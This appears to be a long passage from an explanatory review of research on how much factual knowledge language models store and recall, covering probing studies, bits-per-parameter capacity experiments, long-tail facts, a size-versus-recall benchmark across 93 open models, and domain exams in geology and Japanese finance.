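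Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts inside three small models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, namely a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and they added the right answer if it had not come up. They then measured how well different methods ranked right answers above wrong ones:

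$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in the correct order}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

Some methods used only the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability of writing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct from the numbers the model computes internally. The probe was trained on different questions. If it ranks answers better than every method based on visible behaviour, the model holds information that its output does not reveal.

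One question was who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in three of them, so *K* was 3/8, while the probe ordered all eight correctly.

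The probe beat the best method based on visible outputs for every model and every kind of fact, by 40% on average. The advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so models of similar size differ greatly in how much of their stored knowledge is missing from their outputs. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

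This is good evidence that sampling more answers will not recover everything a model has stored, but weaker evidence that the model knows those answers in the everyday sense. Ranking an answer that the researchers supplied is closer to recognition than to recall. The probe could also be partly detecting that the supplied answers are real names, while some of the wrong ones may be invented. But a better probe might find facts that this one missed.

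The study also allows a rough estimate of how many errors involve facts the models have stored but fail to recall. The three models averaged 21.2% when they gave their single most likely answer. Using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. The full gain of 10.8 points is about 14% of the 78.8 points of errors. In the Wikipedia study, about a third of the facts that Gemma 3 4B did not know were encoded in the model, compared with about half for the 12B model. The estimates differ because the facts and definitions differ, but none of them suggests that most of a 4B model's errors are failures of recall.

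### How much better recall could help

Thinking seems to help small models less than large ones in recovering stored facts. Calderon and colleagues found a recovery rate of 40 to 65% in models trained to think. From the published profiles, the rate is about 11% for Gemma 3 4B and 18% for Gemma 3 12B. Thinking also made these two models less consistent. They answered more questions correctly in at least one of eight attempts, but fewer in nearly all eight. Size may not be the cause, because the Gemma 3 models were not specially trained to think and were only told to reason step by step.

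Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that while thinking, a model may write down related facts that help it retrieve the answer, but if it invents one of them, the final answer is more likely to be wrong too. They improved accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning whose factual statements were all true. A small model has fewer related facts to draw on, so it probably invents them more often, though this can happen in models of any size.

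Training could also help models recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* argues that reasoning models learn mainly from mathematics and code, where good reasoning follows logical steps, while the best way to retrieve a fact may be to write whatever helps bring it to mind. It found that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more of the facts they have stored.

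Nobody has published either kind of analysis for AA-Omniscience, but the estimates allow a rough calculation. If 14% of Qwen3.5-9B's errors involved facts it had stored, and it could recall all of them, its accuracy would rise from 14.7% to about 27%. If the share were a third, accuracy would reach about 43%, slightly above GPT-5's score on the same version. Both figures are probably too high because the model already had thinking on and has probably stored fewer of the test's specialist details, which are likely rarer in training text than facts from Wikipedia.

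## How many facts a parameter can hold

Experiments with invented facts suggest that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model has room for roughly 160 million facts, far more than a professional exam covers. Small models therefore probably don't fail specialist questions simply because they run out of room. Size matters more because it affects which facts a model learns from its training text, and small models miss the rare ones first.

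### Counting bits in invented biographies

Nobody knows how many facts trillions of tokens of web text contain, so the share a model has stored can't be measured. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their program gave each imaginary person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and then wrote a short biography. It had 50 wordings for each attribute and chose new ones each time the person appeared. Since the values were random, a model could learn them only by memorising them.

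The amount of information in a fact depends on how many values it could have taken. The program picked each birth city from a list of 200, so a city holds log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. An employer (263 options) holds 8.0 bits, and a birth date (67,200 options) holds 16.0. The university, field of study and choice of two pronouns bring the total to 47.6 bits per person, plus a few more for the name.

Partial knowledge counts too. If a model gives probability *q* to the right value out of *D* equally likely ones, it has stored log₂(*Dq*) bits about it. For a birth city, that is 7.6 bits if the model is certain, 6.6 if it gives the right city a probability of one half, and zero if it gives it 1 in 200. Leaving names aside, the capacity of a model with *P* parameters is the sum over all people and attributes, divided by *P*:

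$$R = \frac{1}{P}\sum \log_2(Dq)$$

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on up to 10 million biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models that stored the most per parameter held about 2 bits, and none held more than 2.3. Changing the depth or width, or switching from the GPT-2 design to Llama's or Mistral's, made little difference. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token stored less per total parameter than an ordinary model, but only by a factor of 1.3. A model's total parameter count therefore predicts how much it can store better than the number it uses per token.

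At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte. That is enough for 160 million facts if each takes 50 bits, about as much as one biography, or about a billion if each fact is a single birth city. Both estimates depend on the 2-bit result holding for a model eight times larger than any in the experiment.

### Repetition, junk text and rounding

The 2-bit figure comes from near-ideal conditions, where the text contained little except the facts and repeated each one 1,000 times. The table uses Allen-Zhu and Li's results to estimate how many facts the same 4-billion-parameter model could hold under other conditions, again at 50 bits per fact.

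| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts stored (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 160 |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 160 |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 56 |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 80 |
| 100 exposures, mixed with junk text | 0.05 | 4 |
| 100 exposures, mixed with junk text, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 40 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixed with junk text | 0.8 | 62 |

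An exposure is one appearance of a fact, in any wording. A single pass through the web may expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times and to an obscure drug interaction once.

The junk text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens and consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, who each came up too rarely for the model to learn about them. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge it stored by a factor of about 20. The harm came from the variety of the junk, since repetitive text about the same 1,000 people did no damage.

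Labeling the useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia passage. The token came with no explanation, but the model learned during training to store more of the text that followed it.

The 4-bit result matters to anyone who shrinks a small model to fit on a laptop. Allen-Zhu and Li got it with a single rounding tool, applied after training, and they suggest that training with the rounding in place may work better. A model that stores far fewer facts than it can hold might also lose less when rounded to 4 bits.

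### Other measurements of capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string held 704 bits. They added strings until the total memorised stopped rising. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the 16 added bits per parameter stored no memorised data.

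The two figures measure different things. A model can memorise a random string by learning to continue it exactly as written, but to learn a biography it must connect a name with an attribute across many wordings. The 3.6 bits are best read as raw storage, so they don't mean that a model holds 80% more usable facts than Allen-Zhu and Li found. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range and looks for the same link between size and recall in released models, which the next section covers.

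Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts from a register of 10 million companies, such as founding dates and legal representatives. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could recall with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in a straight line with model size, up to models of half a billion parameters. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, *E*, and levelled off at about 1,000:

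$$C(E) = C^* - a\,e^{-bE}$$

Here *C*\* is the capacity after unlimited training, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts to that standard.

Lu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, and estimate that storing all of it would take a trillion parameters and 100 training passes. That works out to 60 million facts for a 4-billion-parameter model. Allen-Zhu and Li's result for 100 exposures gives 80 million, assuming 50 bits per fact. The 50-bit figure is only illustrative, so the close match is partly luck, but the two estimates seem to be of the same order of magnitude.

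The latest study appears at first to challenge the 2-bit figure. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments trained models too briefly and tuned too few settings. They trained one-layer models for up to 40,000 exposures, until each model recalled every fact in its set. The layer itself hardly had to grow to hold more facts, and 4,617 parameters were enough for 49,920 facts.

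However, every person or thing in these facts had its own token, and the model also has a table with a row of parameters for each token. On the largest set, this table held 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest sets, which supports the older result for the model as a whole. Real models have a fixed vocabulary and build most names from several tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether their inner layers could store facts in as few parameters.

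### Why spare room does not mean specialist knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and at most 16 billion in textbooks, so their estimate assumes under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. They state this as a belief and have no measurement to support it. Whether a 7B model could hold everything depends on what counts as knowledge, since the 15 billion facts in Wikidata would exceed 14 billion bits even at one bit each.

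An exam covers far less than a small model can hold. At 50 bits each, the 182,800 public training questions of MedMCQA, an Indian medical test, come to about 9 million bits, or 0.1% of the capacity of a 4-billion-parameter model. If medicine contained 100 times as many facts, they would still take up only about 11%. Yet Qwen3.5-9B, the best small model on that test, got a quarter of the questions wrong, even though they were multiple-choice.

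Some of those errors come from faulty questions or failed recall. Most of the rest probably come from how models learn. A fact that few documents mention gets few exposures in training, and it competes for parameters with everything else in the training text. Developers also don't assemble that text with a medical exam in mind.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Evidence that rare facts are the problem goes back to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They could do this only for models with public training text, including BLOOM, a family with up to 176 billion parameters.

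The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts overstate the number of exposures. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents by hand, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether relevant documents cause better answers, since questions about rare facts might simply be harder. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every relevant document for a selection of questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the deletion changed little because the first model had already done badly. This is good evidence that a model well inside the small class learns a fact from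 documents about it.

Their forecast for larger models was far too pessimistic. Extending the trend for BLOOM on questions with under 100 relevant documents, they calculated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the source passage, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The strongest models now encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and no model of known size is close to 10¹⁵ parameters. Better training has evidently helped with rare facts in ways they could not have predicted from the BLOOM trend.

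Later tests find the same pattern. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were less accurate the more obscure the subject, and answered only about 10% of questions about academic research. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review, concludes that failures on rare and specialist knowledge have persisted even as larger models improved on average.

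Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were accurate. Thirty-seven of the models gave better references on topics with more published work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled lesser-known papers.

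Qwen3-8B may have reused surnames because it lacked the facts. Its 236 references used only 62 different surnames for first authors, and "Smith" appeared on every topic. Even the largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. Smith and colleagues could not see the models' training text, and the number of published works is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in it. Their study broadens the earlier finding, but the retraining experiment is still the stronger evidence of cause.

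### Competition for the same parameters

A model may fail to learn a fact even if its training text repeats it. According to Morris and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. Training therefore has to discard nearly all the detail and keep whatever most helps the model predict the next token.

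In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this competition directly by mixing invented biographies with ordinary web text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of them when their share was 40%. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from a 20% share, even after about 3,000 exposures to each person.

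That seems to contradict the milder losses Allen-Zhu and Li found after 1,000 exposures, when only an eighth of the text was useful. The results probably differ because their junk text consisted of random facts that appeared too rarely to be worth learning, while real web text always has more grammar, style and common knowledge for a model to learn.

Gu and colleagues explain the sudden jump by treating capacity as a budget. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency *f* in the training text. Spending one more bit of capacity on it lowers the average prediction error by about *f*. Spending that bit on ordinary web text lowers the error too, but by less and less as the model grows. If the error on web text falls with capacity *M* as

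$$L(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

then one more bit lowers it by αA*M*^−(α+1). Training should store the fact only if *f* is larger than that, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

$$f_{\min} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

A model may therefore fail to learn a fact it has room for, because using the same parameters elsewhere reduces the error more. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the error on web text and measured 1.15 on the biographies. At the measured value, a fact must appear about 14 times as often (10^1.15) for a model one-tenth the size to learn it. On questions about real Wikipedia subjects, larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families could also answer about less popular subjects, though the required popularity fell at different rates between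 families.

When Gu and colleagues removed half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies but kept the set's share of the training text the same, the model learned four times as many facts. Each remaining biography appeared twice as often, which probably raised many of them above the frequency needed for the model to learn them.

Later training can also erase what a model learned earlier. Lu and colleagues trained a model on the longitudes of companies until it recalled 20.9% of them, then trained it on book authors, after which it recalled none of the longitudes. Developers usually mix their sources, so the effect is surely weaker in practice, but a specialist fact that appears only early in training could still be lost. Lu and colleagues also found that teaching a model to classify sentences reduced the number of facts it memorised, so skills and facts use the same capacity.

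The usual training mix favours common knowledge. Gu and colleagues report that over 95% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, come from the web and under 0.1% from Wikipedia. Switching to another large collection may not help much, since Kandpal and colleagues found that the same facts tended to be common or rare across five such collections (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Developers can instead add specialist text, which a later section covers.

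### How professional knowledge differs from invented facts

Unlike random facts, much professional knowledge is connected. A pharmacist who knows how a class of drugs works can predict many side effects of a new one, so a model that learns the mechanism may need fewer bits than it would to store each side effect separately. Experiments have produced mixed results on how well models exploit such links. Lu and colleagues found that a model stored a fact and its reverse as though they were unrelated. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller models sufficed for facts with a regular structure, such as sibling relations that hold in both directions. That advantage disappeared when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so limited tuning may explain Lu and colleagues' result.

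Other features of professional knowledge probably make it harder to store. A biography gives each person one birth city, and every mention agrees. The right dose of a drug can depend on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines. Guidelines also change, and the training text contains both old and new versions. None of these experiments measured how many bits such a rule takes or how many exposures a model needs to learn it. The closest is a small test by Gu and colleagues of one procedure, calculating the slope of a line between two points. It showed the same threshold as the biographies, which suggests that rare methods can go unlearned as rare facts do.

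Whether a model can use a fact it has stored also depends on how varied the wording was in training. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter on biographies that came in many wordings, and after some practice on questions about other people, their models could answer questions about most of what they had stored. When each biography had only one wording, models stored nearly as many bits, but earlier work by the same researchers had shown that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about the biographies. A clause in a building code or a value in a data sheet often appears in nearly the same words everywhere, so a small model may be able to complete the sentence but still fail an exam question about it.

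## Size and factual recall across 93 open models

In Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, open-weight models score about 16 percentage points higher on a test of increasingly obscure facts for each tenfold increase in parameters. The paper compares 93 models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The experiments with invented facts used models of half a billion parameters or fewer, so Li's results help to show whether size limits recall in the models people use. It seems to, but part of the result comes from how Li chose the questions, and size is less closely linked to scores on tests of professional subjects.

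### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li chose facts that a model cannot derive from other facts it stores. A model may infer that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year out of about 500 still takes 9 bits of stored information.

The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 generated 401 of them, and about four-fifths of those were easy, because GPT-5 could not generate questions about facts it could not recall. Another 557 come from Wikidata and cover subjects such as universities, museums, bridges and towns. For a further 345, the correct answer gives a named computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li added the other 97 by hand.

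Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, if all the larger ones did too. If a smaller model got a question right and a larger one got it wrong, Li dropped the question, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Questions that all six models missed make up the seventh tier.

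| Tier | Smallest reference model to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | The composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | The founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
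| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill lies |

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. A correct answer earns one point, while wrong answers and refusals earn nothing. On questions about researchers, naming the right field without any supporting detail earns half a point. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven tier scores. An automatic check later flagged 89 questions, mostly because two people or places shared a name, and the results use the remaining 1,311.

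An earlier version of the test deducted a point for each wrong answer. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that Li's program had raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper described them as unadjusted. The difference changed the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 1.5 to 4.9 trillion parameters. Li then dropped the penalty, which removed the discrepancy, but now a model that declines to state a fact it knows scores the same as one that never learned it.

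### Two predictions from the fitted line

With the score *A* in percent and the number of parameters *N* in billions, the line through the 93 models is

$$A = 24.2 + 15.9\,\log_{10} N$$

Its R² is 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between models.

Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters should add 15.9 × log₁₀(12/4), or 7.6 points. Gemma 3, which is not on the ladder, gains 7.0 points, from 33.0% at 4B to 40.0% at 12B.

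Going from 9 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters should add 15.9 × log₁₀(1,600/9), or about 36 points. Qwen3.5-9B scores 44.1%, and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 77.3% with thinking, 33 points more. Without thinking, it scores 60.1%, 16 points more than Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the percentage of points earned in each tier.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
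| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97 | 94 | 48 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 98 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 | 77.3 |

Qwen3.5-9B nearly matches the large model on common reference knowledge. Over 60% of the gap between them comes from tiers 4 and 5, where the large model still answers most questions and Qwen3.5-9B answers few.

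Scores on tier 7, the hardest tier, mean little for small models. The tiny SmolLM2 360M scores 18%, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes part of the tier 7 scores to lucky or partly informed guesses and notes that nine of the questions are too easy for the tier.

### How precise the relation is

Li mainly wanted to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores, and the errors in such estimates show how loosely score and size are related. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's score implies about 18 billion parameters, with an interval from roughly 6 to 58 billion.

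A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to 8 points, slightly more than the expected gain from tripling a model's size. A well-trained 4B model can therefore match a poorly trained 12B one. Ministral 8B scores 45.9%, almost the same as Gemma 3 27B at 46.5%, while Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scores 34.0%. The 12-point difference between Ministral 8B and Nemotron, which are nearly the same size, is as large as the line predicts between models with 2 and 12 billion parameters. A line fitted only to the 18 tested models in that size range has a similar slope, but size explains only about half of the variation in their scores.

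Some of the largest gaps between a model's actual size and the size its score implies come from refusals. Hermes 3 has 405 billion parameters but scores like a model with 22 billion, and in tier 5 it declined nearly every question it did not answer correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking declined about 64% of tier 5, and its score implies 181 billion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion. Nemotron Nano 9B V2 declined half of tier 3, so its low score may also understate its knowledge. In the other direction, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores like a model with 1.5 trillion.

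The R² of 0.91 somewhat overstates the fit, because Li excluded models that refused unusually often or that post-training had damaged. It is 0.815 on the 100 open-weight models in Li's analysis of release dates, which probably include some of the excluded models. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, its text lists Nemotron-70B among the worst outliers, with an estimated size of about 490 billion parameters, but its full results give 86 billion. Li discloses that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under spoken direction, which may explain such errors.

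### Total parameters and thinking mode

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain only 41%. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token but scores 44.8%, close to the 46.6% of Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for invented biographies.

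Thinking mode added 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of settings or versions, and it helped in 18 of them. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without the two largest gains, the average falls to 1.3 points. Thinking helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and not at all in tier 7, as one would expect if thinking helps a model recall stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

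Calderon and colleagues found a larger benefit from thinking, but they measured recovery only on facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall directly. Li's average covers every question, including those the model could already answer and those it had no chance of answering. It also includes the effect of thinking on refusals, to which Li attributes most of the losses. None of the 30 pairs includes a small open-weight model, so the average may not apply to such models.

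### Little gain over time at a fixed size

If the Densing Law applied to factual recall, a new 8B model should know far more than an old one. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the regression:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 t$$

Here *A* is the score as a fraction and *t* is the release date in months. Before the date is added, β₁ is 0.149. If the required size halves every 3.5 months, then waiting 3.5 months should help as much as doubling the number of parameters, so the law predicts a monthly gain of

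$$\frac{0.149 \times \log_{10} 2}{3.5} = 0.0129$$

The measured value of β₂ was 0.0013 (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), or 1.6 points a year, compared with a predicted 15.4. Even the top of the interval, about 4 points a year, is less than the gain from doubling a model's size.

Li concludes that newer models do not hold more factual knowledge for their size than older ones. The result rules out progress at the pace of the Densing Law but leaves room for slow improvement. Without the six models below 1 billion parameters, the estimate rises to 2.4 points a year. If newer models decline more questions, as Li finds in several families, the scores would understate some gains. Still, two models of similar size fit the overall pattern. Llama 3 8B, from spring 2024, scores 43.8%, and Qwen3.5-9B, released about two years later, scores 44.1% with thinking.

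Li ran the same regression on the scores that developers had published for four other tests.

| | Open models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Gain at a fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond, about 7 on the broad exams in MMLU, and almost nothing on SimpleQA, which tests unaided recall. These different rates are probably the clearest explanation of how a 9B model can match the expert score on GPQA Diamond but answer only one question in seven on AA-Omniscience. The exact rates are uncertain because the published scores come from different laboratories and settings, and newer models more often use thinking mode.

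### How much of the result comes from the design

The slope of 15.9 points largely results from how the reference models define the tiers. If every reference model did exactly what the tier rules require, Qwen2.5 0.5B would answer all of tier 1 and nothing else, for a score of 1/7, or 14%. Kimi K2.5 would answer five of the seven tiers and score 71%. The reference models alone would therefore show a gain of 57 points for a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase.

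A test with more easy questions, or more obscure ones, would have a different slope. The predicted 36-point difference between models with 9 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters therefore applies only to Li's mix of questions, not to a medical or engineering exam.

The design does not guarantee that other developers' models will fall on the same line. Gemma 3's score rises steadily across its five sizes, from 14.3% at 270 million parameters to 46.5% at 27 billion, and the Llama models show a similar rise. But the selection of questions may have contributed to this pattern too. Some of the questions Li dropped were ambiguous, while others may have covered facts that appeared more often in the smaller reference model's training text. Dropping the second kind removes evidence that something other than size affects recall.

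Li accepts that there is some circularity but replies that the fit barely changes, with an R² of 0.907, when each model's size is predicted from the others. This shows that the reference models' own scores do not drive the fit, but it does not address how the questions were selected, because the same questions are used. SimpleQA is better evidence because OpenAI did not use Li's ladder to choose its questions. Size still explains 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, though only among ten models.

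Larger models also tend to be trained on more text, so a correlation across models cannot isolate the effect of parameter count. The controlled experiments with invented facts are stronger evidence that size itself matters.

Recall also depends on the kind of fact. In the three most obscure tiers, 43% of the questions are about computer scientists, and founding years make up much of the rest. Li found that fame alone does not predict whether models recall a fact. For the best-known Wikidata subjects, models recalled 73% of names but only 47% of founding years, probably because most documents that mention a famous bridge don't include the year it opened. After adjusting for a subject's prominence, the founding years of journals were 20 points easier than expected and those of towns 31 points harder.

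Much professional knowledge may follow the same rule. A drug's name appears in far more documents than its dose for a patient with kidney disease, so a model may identify the drug but get that dose wrong. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* contains no such questions, and no human experts took the test, so it does not measure how far small models trail them.

### Petroleum geology and Japanese finance

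In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, Ermilov (2026) tested 72 models, 32 of them open-weight, on 505 four-choice questions about oil and gas geology and engineering. Llama 3.2 3B scored 57.6% and Gemma 3 12B scored 82.2%. The 24.6-point gap overstates the effect of size because the models come from different developers. Within the Gemma 3 family, going from 4B to 12B added 10.9 points. The table compares seven open models' scores on FormationEval with their scores on Li's test.

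| | Petroleum geoscience (%) | Li's obscure facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 79.6 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7 | 42.2 |

Qwen3-8B beats Gemma 3 27B on the geology questions but does worse on obscure facts. Nemotron Nano 9B V2 likewise beats Llama 3.1 8B on geology but does worse on obscure facts. Ermilov found that Ministral 3B scored 79.2% on geology, well above Llama 3.1 8B. Training seems to matter more on the geology exam than on Li's test of obscure facts, perhaps because textbook concepts appear often enough in training text for a small model to learn them, and because reasoning helps a model choose among the listed answers.

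The geology test has a flaw that could hide part of the effect of size. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from two textbooks and an online course, and in 43.2% of them the right answer is the longest of the four. Always choosing the longest answer would score 43%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ermilov, a petrophysicist who checked a sample of questions from every chapter, argues that the cue should not distort comparisons because it is the same for every model. But models with less knowledge have more to gain from it, so the true gap between small and large models may be wider than the scores suggest.

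Finance exams give a more direct measure of country-specific professional knowledge. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) contains 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. All six exams took place after the training cutoffs that the developers report, so contamination is unlikely. Across nine open-weight models, the correlation between score and total parameters was 0.82. Most or all of these models are far above the small class, and the largest have 2.8 trillion parameters.

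Even at that scale, size only partly explains the scores. Kimi K3's developer post-trained it further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 3.5 points higher with no added parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with about twice as many parameters.

Sugiura and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures by cause. Missing or misstated knowledge was the most common cause overall, and pure arithmetic errors were rare. In a typical failure, a model explained the purpose of a law correctly but could not list its requirements. The nine open models gained between 9.5 and 29.9 points when they could use a terminal and the web, which supports this diagnosis. The models that did best without tools still tended to do best with them, perhaps because subject knowledge helps in choosing what to look up.

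### Open-ended answers and literary analysis

Most knowledge tests ask about facts that the test makers picked. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked models to write down everything they knew about each of 500 subjects from Wikipedia, as short statements linking the subject to another item. Precision, *P*, is the share of those statements that reference documents support. Recall, *R*, is the share of the facts in the documents that the model mentioned. The final score combines them:

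$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Among ten open-weight models, this score correlated at 0.81 with the logarithm of total parameters. Gemma 3's score rose from 0.093 at 4B parameters to 0.203 at 12B, but only to 0.224 at 27B. No model mentioned more than 35% of the reference facts.

Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 0.119, below Gemma 3 12B. Much of that deficit may come from the prompt. In a separate experiment, Giordano and Razniewski asked Scout which kinds of fact were relevant, then asked about each kind in turn. This raised its score from 0.114 to 0.198.

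The correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 come from only ten and nine models, respectively, so the 95% interval for each runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.95. Both results are good evidence that larger models tend to know more, but they give only a rough estimate of how closely knowledge follows size.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant link between parameter count and score. The test has 236 open-ended questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, and six of the people who wrote the reference answers marked the responses. The 14 open-weight models ranged from about 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B scored 51.1%, ahead of DeepSeek R1, which scored 49.1% with over 20 times as many parameters.

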